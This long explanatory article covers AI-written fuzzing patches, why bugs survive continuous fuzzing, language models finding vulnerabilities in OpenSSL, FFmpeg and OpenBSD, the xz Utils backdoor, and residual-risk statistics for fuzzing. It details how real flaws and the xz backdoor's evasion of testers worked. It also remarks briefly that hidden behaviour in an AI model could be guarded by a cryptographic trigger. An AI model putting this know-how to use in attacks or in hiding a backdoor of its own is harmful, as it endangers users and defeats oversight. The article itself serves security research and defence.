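In July 2026 Google began attaching patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that finding more vulnerabilities gives maintainers more work. When OSS-Fuzz finds a vulnerability, it now passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, which looks for the cause and writes a fix. Google checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the input that triggered the crash, and still passes its tests. For now, Google engineers also review every patch. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code.

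The programme covers only memory-safety vulnerabilities in C and C++. If the mix of bugs is still similar to the one Ding and Le Goues found, most reports will come without a patch, but the bugs that do get one will be the more serious ones.

The engineers' review is probably important, because a patch can stop the crash and pass the project's tests and still be wrong, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two more recent models patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities, and few of the patches succeeded. Some blocked only one of several ways to trigger the flaw, and others satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, chose difficult cases and did not test CodeMender, so CodeMender's failure rate may be much lower. Kilian and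 Ingram describe the human review as a temporary measure and do not say how many patches their engineers have rejected.

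## Which bugs survive years of continuous fuzzing?

Most known bugs that survive are in code that no harness reaches or that fails only under a rare condition the fuzzer never produces. A few cause no crash. Since 2024, language models that read source code have found all three kinds of bug in some of the most heavily fuzzed software.

### Code the harness never reaches

On 1 November 2022 the OpenSSL project fixed two flaws in how its software checked email addresses in certificates. It had announced them in advance as critical, but lowered the rating to high because exploitation seemed unlikely, according to the security company Rapid7. One of them, CVE-2022-3602, let an attacker use a malicious certificate to write four bytes past the end of a buffer. The faulty function decoded punycode, a way of writing names in non-Latin scripts using plain letters and digits.

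OpenSSL already had a certificate harness, and OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing OpenSSL for more than five years. *Why CVE-2022-3602 was not detected by fuzz testing* (2022) traces the steps that lead to the decoder:

1. A program asks OpenSSL to verify a certificate.
2. OpenSSL builds a chain from that certificate to an authority it trusts.
3. It checks whether the authorities in the chain may vouch for the names in the certificate.
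4. If one of those names is an email address that contains punycode, it calls the decoder.

The harness parsed certificates but never called OpenSSL's verification code, so it did not reach the first step. Jonathan Metzman of Google then pointed out that another OpenSSL harness did reach that code. But that harness always stopped at the second step because its certificates did not form a valid chain. The analyst changed the certificate harness to get past this step, but it still could not reach the decoder because the name check required another well-formed certificate.

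The day after the release, Boeck showed that a trivial harness could find the bug if it called the decoder directly. The hindsight objection to his Heartbleed experiment applies here too, because he knew which function to test. But the decoder parsed untrusted data, which made it an obvious thing to fuzz. The analyst suspected that developers had seen a certificate harness and assumed it could reach all the parsers. The faulty code was also only about a year old, so it had survived a much shorter period of fuzzing than the rest of OpenSSL.

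### Projects that OSS-Fuzz barely tests

Ubuntu uses GStreamer to play videos and make thumbnails of them. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub Security Lab reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it, although it had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which reached about 19 percent of its code. OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the harnesses for the compression library bzip2 reached 93 percent of its code.

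GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* lists all 29 bugs. Twenty were reads or writes outside a buffer, and seven were attempts to use a null pointer. Ordinary sanitizers and crashes reveal errors like these, so the fuzzers would have reported any they triggered.

Most of the bugs were in the code for two video formats, MP4 and MKV. An MP4 file consists of nested boxes, each of which begins with its own size, so inserting bytes makes the sizes wrong, as in SNMP messages. Real videos are also large, which makes them slow seeds. The researcher therefore wrote a program that built small files from scratch:

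1. It created a random tree of empty boxes.
2. It gave each box a random type from a list of MP4 box types.
3. It put a few bytes of filler into the innermost boxes.
4. It calculated the sizes from the innermost boxes outwards.

The fuzzer could then overwrite the filler without making any size wrong. Starting from about four million of these files, it found some of the most interesting bugs, which fuzzing had missed until then. GStreamer's developers were still fixing similar bugs in April 2026, including a buffer overflow in the MKV code, according to a message on the oss-sec mailing list.

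Coverage figures can also leave out code that users depend on. Poppler, a PDF library, had 16 harnesses and about 60 percent coverage. But Evince, the document viewer that used Poppler on Ubuntu, also relied on DjVuLibre, a library for an old scanned-document format. OSS-Fuzz did not include DjVuLibre in its Poppler build, and a flaw in DjVuLibre let an attacker take over the computer of a user who opened a malicious file.

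Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years when researchers reported new vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed in the code that writes metadata. Researchers usually concentrate on the code that reads files, because attackers can supply files directly.

GitHub's researcher thinks joining OSS-Fuzz can give developers false confidence, because they feel that Google is protecting their project and stop checking. He aims for more than 90 percent coverage before he tries anything else, including sanitizers.

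### Code that runs constantly but rarely fails

High coverage is not enough either. GitHub's researcher gives an example from a simple web server, which divides one number by 4,312 minus a padding value that the visitor chooses:

| Padding | Divisor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,312 | Normal |
| 4,311 | 1 | Normal |
| 4,312 | 0 | Crash |

A fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without a crash. The padding value does not affect which branch the program takes, so the fuzzer does not favor an input with a padding of 4,311 over one with a padding of 0. AFL++ can copy compared values into the input, but that does not help here because the program never compares the padding with anything.

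The researcher proposes adding artificial branches that divide a variable's possible values into ranges, so that reaching a new range counts as new coverage. Doing this for every variable would create too many branches, so a person has to choose the important variables. libFuzzer's option to track the numbers used in divisions would work here.

Other bugs need more data or time than a fuzzer allows. CVE-2022-40303, in the XML library libxml2, requires an input larger than 2 GB, while AFL normally limits inputs to 1 MB. A bug in Poppler appears only after a counter has gone up 2^32 times, which took 12 hours in a demonstration, while fuzzers usually give each run well under a second. The researcher knows of no effective way to fuzz for such bugs and recommends static analysis, symbolic execution or reading the code.

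### Failures without a crash

Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that many programs use to log events. If a logged message contained text in a particular format, Log4j would contact a server named in the text and could run code from it. The developers had added this lookup feature deliberately, so nothing crashed. A fuzzer that produced such text would have triggered at most a failed connection.

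Log4Shell did not strictly survive continuous fuzzing, because Log4j was not being continuously fuzzed until Google arranged for OSS-Fuzz to test it after the disclosure. Jazzer, the Java fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz uses, also gained a check for the kind of lookup that Log4Shell exploited, which gave fuzzers an oracle for a failure that people already knew about.

Two flaws that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026 are better examples, because OpenSSL had been in OSS-Fuzz for about nine years. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* describes both:

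- One affected OCB, a method that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks and adds a tag that reveals tampering. On some processors, a low-level function left any bytes after the last full block unencrypted and outside the protection of the tag. In a 20-byte message, the last four bytes would have been readable.
- The other affected a command that signs files. For some types of signature, it signed only the first 16 MB of a larger file and reported success.

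Comparing OpenSSL's output with another library's could have revealed the first flaw. However, most programs use a higher-level function that avoids the flaw, and a harness that used the same function would have missed it.

### What language models found by reading the code

Google, the security company AISLE and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have each reported such finds in well-known projects:

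| Finding | Reported by | Confirmed by | Earlier fuzzing | Likely reason fuzzers missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, one bug, October 2024 | Google | SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day | In OSS-Fuzz since 2017 or earlier, but the bug was in unreleased code | The harnesses omitted the function or had an old copy |
| OpenSSL, 20 bugs, September 2025 to April 2026 | AISLE | OpenSSL, whose records credit AISLE for January's 12 | About nine years | Varies, and OpenSSL gives no explanation |
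| FFmpeg, one bug, April 2026 | Anthropic | FFmpeg, which thanked Anthropic for its patches | By Google since about 2012 | One video frame needs 65,536 parts |
| OpenBSD, one bug, April 2026 | Anthropic | OpenBSD, which released a patch | Unclear | Needs an extreme number at the right moment in a connection |

**SQLite.** Google's Big Sleep agent looks for variants of earlier bugs. The team gave it recent changes to SQLite and asked it to search for related problems, as Google Project Zero (2024) explains. SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function did not allow for −1 and wrote outside an array, which this short query is enough to trigger:

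```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The agent initially suspected a different function. Its test needed a missing component, so it switched to `generate_series`, which produces lists of numbers. The new test caused a slightly different failure from the one the agent was looking for, and an assertion written by SQLite's developers stopped the program and exposed the bug.

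The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, using a version of SQLite that included the function and a corpus that contained the right keywords. AFL had not found it after 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary did not seem to help much, and the team concluded that AFL could find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very similar to the query. A grammar-based fuzzer might have done better, since AFL has the same difficulty with SQL's syntax as with JavaScript's.

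AISLE, which sells an automated system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, reported all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed on 27 January 2026. OpenSSL's technical chief, Tomáš Mráz, confirmed this, and the project's records credit one of them jointly to AISLE and a researcher from another company. OpenSSL rated one of the 12 as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) endorsed AISLE's account.

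According to OpenSSL's descriptions, nine of the 12 bugs cause invalid memory accesses, which crash a program or trigger AddressSanitizer. The most serious copies a field into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length, much like the loop in cb that failed in the first Wisconsin study. Another is in a function that reads the name stored in a key file. The main function for opening such files doesn't use the buggy code, so a harness that called only that function could not have found the bug.

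AISLE had also found three of the four vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in 2025 up to late October, according to *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025). It then found five of the seven announced in April 2026, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. Fort founded the company, so he has an interest in how these figures look. AISLE's share also depends on how many other people are searching, and by April the competition had grown. An Anthropic employee reported one of AISLE's five bugs 63 days after AISLE did, and several other groups reported another.

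**FFmpeg and OpenBSD.** Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program and its source code and asking it to find a vulnerability. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Each copy could run the program to test its ideas, and another copy then reviewed each report.

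FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into slices. It records which slice each part of the picture belongs to in a table of 16-bit numbers, where 65,535 means "no slice yet". The slice counter can go higher than that, so if a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one is numbered 65,535. The program then treats positions outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its buffer. Real videos use only a few slices per frame.

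The FFmpeg mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Anthropic says automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. An AFL-style fuzzer would have had little to guide it towards the failure, because it treats all execution counts above 127 as the same and so would not distinguish a frame with 60,000 slices from one with 200. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg expressed thanks for the patches, which confirms the bug but not the figure of five million. Carlini and colleagues themselves consider the bug hard to exploit and do not rate it critical.

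The OpenBSD bug was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted a connection over TCP, which carries most internet traffic. When some data goes missing, the receiver tells the sender which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. It compared positions by subtracting them and checking the sign of the result, which gives the wrong answer if they are more than about two billion bytes apart. An attacker could choose a start position that appeared to be both before the gap and after all the data received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap in its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed.

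A fuzzer would have recognised this crash, but to trigger it, the fuzzer would have had to open a connection, create exactly one gap and then send a suitable start position. VentureBeat reports that fuzzers had run against this code, without saying for how long. Carlini and colleagues don't mention fuzzing for this bug, so the bug is weak evidence about what fuzzing misses.

The wider claims are harder to check, because Anthropic had not published details of most of the flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 of the findings the model had rated high or critical. Outside security firms checked most of them. They judged 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be of high or critical severity. By 22 May developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them.

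### What fuzzing finds and how the readers use it

These cases all began with a bug that fuzzing had missed, so they can't show how many bugs a model would miss that fuzzing finds. Google's 150-hour test had the same limitation, because it only checked whether AFL could find one bug that Big Sleep had already found. In 2024, the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as their agent. Models have improved a lot since then, so this may no longer be true, but none of the later reports compares a model with a fuzzer on the same code and budget.

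Models do miss bugs. In September 2026, AISLE announced that it had found six vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used download tool, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. The searches can also be expensive. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which turned up the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A fuzzer can retest a project every day for much less.

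Fuzzers had also found the two Linux bugs that Carlini and colleagues used to show how well Mythos Preview could write attacks. Syzkaller found one of them when its memory checker reported a read outside a buffer. The checker reports only the first invalid access, so it did not report the more dangerous write that the kernel then made to the same place. The model used that write to gain full control of the machine.

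The model-based searches rely on the same oracles as fuzzing. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, sent Mozilla 112 bug reports about Firefox, and Mozilla confirmed all of them. A sanitizer can't confirm a logic flaw, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. Carlini and colleagues say the model can often infer what such code is supposed to do and see that it does something else, but they acknowledge that they then lose their nearly perfect way of checking whether the model is right.

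## Could automated testing have caught the xz Utils backdoor?

Fuzzing almost certainly could not have caught the xz backdoor, because the program that OSS-Fuzz tested did not contain it and activating it required a secret key. Other automated checks could have caught it, and one of them flagged a problem more than three weeks before anyone worked out what was wrong.

Heartbleed and Shellshock were accidents, but somebody wrote the xz backdoor deliberately to break into other people's computers, and worked to hide it from the people and tools that might look for it.

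### Two years of useful work

xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Its core is a library called liblzma. Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless patch. More followed, and they still look harmless in hindsight. In 2022 other accounts, which were probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release.

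On 23 February 2024, Tan added binary files to the project's tests. A compression library needs files like these, including deliberately damaged ones, and the project had long documented that many were made by hand and had no source code. Two of the new files hid a script and compiled machine code.

Tan released version 5.6.0 the next day. The release archive, which Linux distributions download to build their packages, included a build script called `build-to-host.m4` that was not in the public repository. Projects often add such scripts to their archives, but Tan had altered this copy to extract the hidden script from one test file. That script then extracted the machine code from the other file and built it into liblzma.

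The target was sshd, the program that accepts remote logins. It does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that manages a Linux system's services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. The hidden code then replaced a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the replacement looked for a command in the data sent during login and ran it with full control of the machine. It did so only for someone who held a particular private key.

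Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor (CVE-2024-3094) on 29 March 2024. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) says that over several weeks he had noticed remote logins using a lot of processor time and Valgrind reporting memory errors. On his machine, a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds with the old one. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

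### What the fuzzer was running

OSS-Fuzz was testing xz throughout, but it built the code from the public repository, which, as Collin confirms in *xz backdoor*, never contained the code that activated the hidden files. A reviewer or a static analysis tool reading the repository would have found two more opaque test files. A reviewer could also have noticed, as Freund did, that version 5.6.0 did not use the files in any test.

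The build script and the hidden code also checked their surroundings, and each check excluded some group of people who might have noticed something:

| Stage | Condition | Who it excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Source comes from the release archive | Anyone building from the repository, including OSS-Fuzz |
| Build | 64-bit Intel or AMD Linux, with the GCC compiler and GNU linker | Builds with Clang, which OSS-Fuzz normally uses |
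| Build | Part of making a Debian or RPM package | Developers compiling xz by hand |
| Start-up | The program is `/usr/sbin/sshd` | Harnesses that call liblzma directly |
| Start-up | No terminal setting and no debugging settings | People starting sshd from a terminal to study it |
| Login | The sender holds the private key | Everyone except the attacker |

Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. He ran into the start-up conditions himself when he first started sshd outside systemd and the slowdown disappeared.

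Even if OSS-Fuzz had tested the released archive, its build would have left out the hidden code. If the code had been included, it would have stayed mostly inactive in a harness. If a harness had run the real sshd, the fuzzer would still have needed the right key to trigger the backdoor.

### A trigger that needs a private key

A digital signature proves that its sender holds a private key. The sender computes the signature with this key, and the recipient checks it with a matching public key, which anyone may see. The public key makes it easy to check a signature, but forging one with it is infeasible. Modern methods typically aim to make a forgery take around 2^128 steps, far more than any computer could carry out.

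That resembles the magic-value problem with much larger numbers, but the usual ways around a magic value don't work here:

- AFL++ can copy a compared value into the input because the program contains that value. A program that checks signatures contains only the public key.
- Splitting the comparison into single bytes doesn't help, because a signature that is almost right generally fails in the same way as a random one and leaves no partial success to keep.
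- Driller's constraint solver can work backwards through ordinary arithmetic, but working backwards from a public key to a valid signature is the problem that cryptographers designed to be infeasible.

Somebody who hides a behaviour in an AI model could in principle protect it with a similar trigger.

A fuzzer is more likely to find an accidental flaw because nobody chose its trigger. In Boeck's experiment, most possible length values were large enough to expose Heartbleed, and OpenSSL's developers had no reason to reduce the number that were. Someone who hides a flaw deliberately can choose its trigger, the build that contains it and its visible effects, and can change all three after learning how others test the software. The command that the xz backdoor ran would also not have caused a crash, so even a fuzzer that guessed the key would have needed another way to detect the backdoor.

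It can be hard to tell a deliberate flaw from a mistake by the code alone. Lins and colleagues use the term "bugdoor" for a deliberate flaw that its author could plausibly pass off as a mistake. Four days after releasing 5.6.0, Tan put a typo in a test program that the build used to check whether Landlock, a Linux security feature, was available. The test program could then never compile, so xz was always built without Landlock. Cox lists Collin as the committer of the change and suggests that he probably missed the typo. A fuzzer would not have caught it either, because xz runs normally without Landlock.

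### The change to the OSS-Fuzz settings

Two requests about OSS-Fuzz drew attention after the backdoor was disclosed. In March 2023, Tan replaced Collin as the main contact for xz, with Collin's approval, so bug reports went to Tan. On 7 July, Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to disable a feature called ifunc when building xz.

Ifunc lets a library include several versions of a function and pick one when a program starts, for instance the fastest that the processor supports. A small function called a resolver makes the choice. An account named Hans Jansen had contributed the ifunc code to xz two weeks earlier. The backdoor later used that code to run early in sshd's start-up, before Linux locks the table of function addresses against changes.

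Tan's stated reason was that ifunc did not work with AddressSanitizer, and Lins and colleagues accept that OSS-Fuzz had compatibility problems with ifunc. By their account, an automatic check confirmed that Tan had contributed to xz and was one of its contacts, then labelled the request ready to merge. Somebody quickly approved it. Jonathan Metzman of Google later pointed out that developers decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests.

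The request to switch off ifunc probably made no difference to whether fuzzing would have found the backdoor. OSS-Fuzz kept testing the rest of xz. The hidden code did not exist until seven months later, and OSS-Fuzz's build would have left it out even with ifunc on. Some people on the mailing lists suspected that the setting was an extra signal to keep the backdoor out of fuzzing builds, since the malicious build script did nothing if ifunc was off. That is possible, but the attacker already had several other ways to recognise such a build. Cox's timeline treats the request as possibly innocuous in itself, though useful groundwork.

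The change of contact could have mattered more. OSS-Fuzz's reports are private at first, so Tan would have been the first to read about anything suspicious that fuzzing found.

### Valgrind's warning

By 4 March 2024, Fedora's tests of the new library were producing Valgrind errors. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024) shows a run with 112 of them, all from one place in the code. Freund later explained that the hidden code relied on a memory layout that some builds didn't have, which caused errors and sometimes crashes.

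Valgrind, an ordinary memory checker, detected the hidden code even though nobody had supplied the secret key, because the code caused memory errors while setting itself up. AddressSanitizer would probably have missed these errors because the hidden code was already compiled, whereas Valgrind can check a program without recompiling it.

The developers reading the report had no reason to suspect an attack. Richard Jones of Red Hat built Fedora's package without ifunc, which made the errors go away. On 8 March, Tan published a supposed fix that Cox's timeline calls a misdirection. The real fix came the next day, when Tan changed the two test files. Tan said that the original files had used random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce, then released version 5.6.1.

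An oracle can therefore work even against a careful adversary, but someone still has to find out what triggered it. The project's own expert on that question was the attacker. Freund, who was outside the project, kept investigating until he had an explanation.

### Checks that don't need the trigger

Fuzzing may be the wrong tool against an adversary, who can put the trigger out of its reach. Other kinds of automated checks might still have caught the backdoor, because the attacker could not avoid leaving differences behind, but that depends on how practical those checks are.

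Checking release signatures would not have helped, because Tan was an authorised maintainer and personally signed the backdoored archives. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring two of three maintainers to sign, but its analysis of the xz case is only theoretical. The rule would also have been hard to apply to xz, which had two maintainers, one of whom was the attacker.

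Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the malicious script, along with many legitimate differences. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that maintainers routinely add manual pages and ready-made configuration scripts to their archives, so a simple comparison would constantly raise false alarms. Because the malicious script was a modified copy of a standard file, a tool that compared each standard file with its official versions might do better. Malka's listing shows that the genuine script had the serial number 3 and Tan's had 30.

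Malka proposes comparing the finished programs instead. Some software, including xz, builds reproducibly, which means that two builds under the same conditions give bit-for-bit identical files. A distribution could build xz once from the release archive and once from the repository. If the additions to the archive are harmless, the results should match. A difference would mean that something in the archive had changed the program, and testers could detect it without knowing what to look for.

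Reproducible builds alone are not enough. Lins and colleagues point out that building from a compromised archive reproduces the compromise, so the second copy of the source has to come from somewhere else. The comparison also works only where the hidden code gets built in. According to Freund, that meant Debian and RPM packages, so the check would have had the best chance in the distributions the attacker was targeting. Malka develops the idea for another distribution, NixOS, which had shipped the compromised version to its users.

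Timing is the least certain of these checks. A test that measured login time after every library update could have caught a jump from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, but only if it started sshd the way a real system does. The delay came from the hidden code searching the program's memory for functions, and a more patient attacker might have found a faster way to locate them.

### Changes and experiments since 2024

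Arch Linux began building xz from its repository on 28 March, and Haiku, a smaller operating system, switched to copies of the repository two days later. The problem was common at the time. Lins and colleagues found that only 10 of about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on used archives generated automatically from the repository. Collin published clean versions of xz in May. Malka's proposal for NixOS became a research paper in 2025.

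Researchers have also used language models to compare programs. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes giving two models the differences between liblzma 5.4.7 and the compromised 5.6.0. GPT-5 judged the changes malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged them benign when it worked from its own summary of the changes, but malicious when it worked from GPT-5's summary. The models may well have read about the backdoor in training, so this is weak evidence that they would catch an unknown one.

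Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, tried to use fuzzing to detect backdoors. Their tool, Lily, fuzzes each new version of a program for ten minutes and records the kinds of request the program sends to the operating system for each input, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of these kinds of request that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

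One case was vsFTPd, a file server. In 2011 attackers replaced its official release with a version that gave full control of the machine to anyone whose username contained `:)`. AFL++ finds those two characters, and Lily flags the result as abnormal. Across 13 programs with known or planted backdoors, Lily caught the backdoor in 90 percent of runs on single code changes and 83 percent of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2 and 4.3 percent of runs on harmless changes, respectively.

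AFL++ could find the trigger for each of these backdoors within ten minutes in at least some runs. The xz backdoor was not among them, and Kokkonis and colleagues list cryptographic checks like the one in xz as a way to evade their tool. They argue that such a check could backfire on an attacker, because developers might notice new code that the fuzzer never reaches. That is a reasonable deterrent for code in the repository, but a coverage report for xz would not have listed the hidden code.

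Lily would probably also have missed the slowdown that exposed the xz backdoor. It learns what is normal by running the new version, so it treats anything that version does on every run as normal. The backdoor did its slow preparatory work each time sshd started, regardless of who was logging in.

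## What does a long fuzzing run that finds nothing show?

A long run without failures shows that the inputs this fuzzer makes rarely cause a failure that its oracle can detect. A tester can estimate how rarely, but the estimate doesn't cover inputs the fuzzer would never make or code it never ran, such as the xz backdoor.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The fuzzing researcher Marcel Böhme accepts this but argues that a tester can still estimate the chance that more testing of the same kind would find something new, which he calls the residual risk.

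### Counting species

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took his method from ecology. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but can estimate how much is missing from what is in the traps. In Böhme's comparison, each input is a trapped insect, and the path it takes through the program is its species. The estimate is a single division:

```
chance that the next input does something new
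    ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / inputs tried
```

Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing is said to have developed while breaking Enigma codes. We can see why it works by imagining that each recorded input came last. Its behaviour would have been new only if no other input behaved that way. If a billion inputs produced 20 behaviours that occurred exactly once, then 20 of the billion inputs would have shown something new. The next input comes from the same source, so its chance of doing something new is about the same, 20 in a billion or 1 in 50 million. The fuzzer should therefore need about 50 million more inputs to find a new behaviour, which takes about 14 hours at 1,000 inputs a second.

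Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer for a week on djpeg, the image program from Zalewski's "hello" experiment. It never crashed. The first day went as follows:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Estimated wait for a new path | 1 min 36 s | 15 min 9 s |
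| Time since the last new path | 17 min 44 s | 31 s |

AFL displays the time since the last new path but neither of the estimates. A user going by that time alone would have thought that discovery had nearly stopped at 12 hours and was going well at 24 hours, when the opposite was true. In this run, that time often changed by a factor of thousands within a minute.

A related formula, which also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice, estimates how many paths AFL could find if it ran forever. After a day, it estimated that AFL had found about 98 percent of them, which implies a total of roughly 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so the estimate was slightly too low.

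### No failures in n runs

Most new paths are harmless, so the chance of a new path is a cautious overestimate of the chance of a new bug. A first crash would count as new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour of any kind.

A simpler bound ignores paths and uses only the lack of failures. If each input has a chance p of failing, the chance that n inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n. After a billion inputs with no failures, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in a billion inputs of this kind fail.

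If a fuzzer runs a billion inputs and finds nothing, the failure rate could still be about 3 in a billion. At 1,000 inputs a second, that run takes 11.6 days, and a program with that failure rate would fail about every 3.9 days. However long the run, finding nothing is still compatible with an average of about three failures in the same amount of time. Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many inputs.

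In the example with 20 behaviours seen once, the simple bound (3 in a billion) is tighter than the Good-Turing estimate (20 in a billion). A tester who wants to know only how often the program crashes is better served by the simple bound. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether the fuzzer is still making progress.

### The fuzzer's inputs and the attacker's

Both numbers apply to inputs drawn the way this fuzzer draws them, but an attacker chooses inputs. The squaring error in OpenSSL affected one input in 2^128. Someone who tested that function with a billion random numbers would correctly conclude that failures were rarer than 3 in a billion. An attacker who had worked out one bad number could still send it every time.

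Böhme states that his estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. A grammar or a limit on input length rules out other inputs. The estimates also cover only failures that the oracle detects.

### Fuzzers that adapt

The formulas assume that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout the run. Coverage-guided fuzzers break this assumption by design. Once AFL had kept a copy of "hello" that began with the first byte of a JPEG, the second byte, which had been practically out of reach, became easy to find.

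The estimates can be badly wrong early in a run. Böhme used AFL's results on the JPEG library to forecast how much of the code AFL would reach. Eight of the eleven forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual figure. But ten minutes into the run, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, and AFL reached 83.3 percent.

Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries became rarer, and his tests on six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing time in total, seemed to support him. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, were less optimistic. They found that the existing estimators substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers that adapt. They proposed two corrections:

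- Count only the behaviours seen once since the fuzzer last added an input to its corpus.
- Make a separate estimate for each input in the corpus, then average them according to how often the fuzzer picks each one.

The separate estimates worked best in their experiments, while the other correction sometimes still gave too low a figure.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a different error, which makes the estimate too high. It arises when a tester counts blocks of code instead of whole paths, because one input can run many new blocks at once. In the paper's example, the 100th input is the first to enter a long, rarely used part of a program, and the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. The paper's remedy is to count the inputs that ran at least one of those blocks. There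 are three, so the estimate is 3 percent.

They tested the remedy by running AFL++ on eight programs, 20 times each for 24 hours. Coverage guidance was switched off, so the fuzzer did not adapt as it ran. The typical error fell to about a fifth of its previous size, and a tester who stopped at a chosen level of risk would have wasted only about a seventh as much time. The new estimate was still poor on some programs. For the network library libpcap, its average error was nearly five times the true value, compared with almost sixteen times for the old estimate.

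Both problems can occur together in an ordinary AFL run, and they push the estimate in opposite directions. Some researchers have suggested waiting until the number of behaviours seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, when the effect of adaptation should be small. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan to test this, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, before they had any results. They will check whether guided and unguided fuzzing give matching estimates at that point. They will also fuzz artificial programs in which they know exactly how much code is reachable. They allow that the bias may shrink, level off or grow again during a run. Böhme or his co-author Danushka Liyanage worked on every one of these studies, so the estimates have had little independent checking.

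### The cost of the next bug

If a run has stopped finding bugs, the obvious response is to use more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how much this helps. They used more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs:

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
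| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for libxml2) | 10 |

They simulated the extra machines by treating a six-hour run on one machine as a three-hour run on two, and so on. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so the results are optimistic.

More machines can find the same bugs much faster. On 512 machines, libFuzzer would have needed less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities in the test suite that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs.

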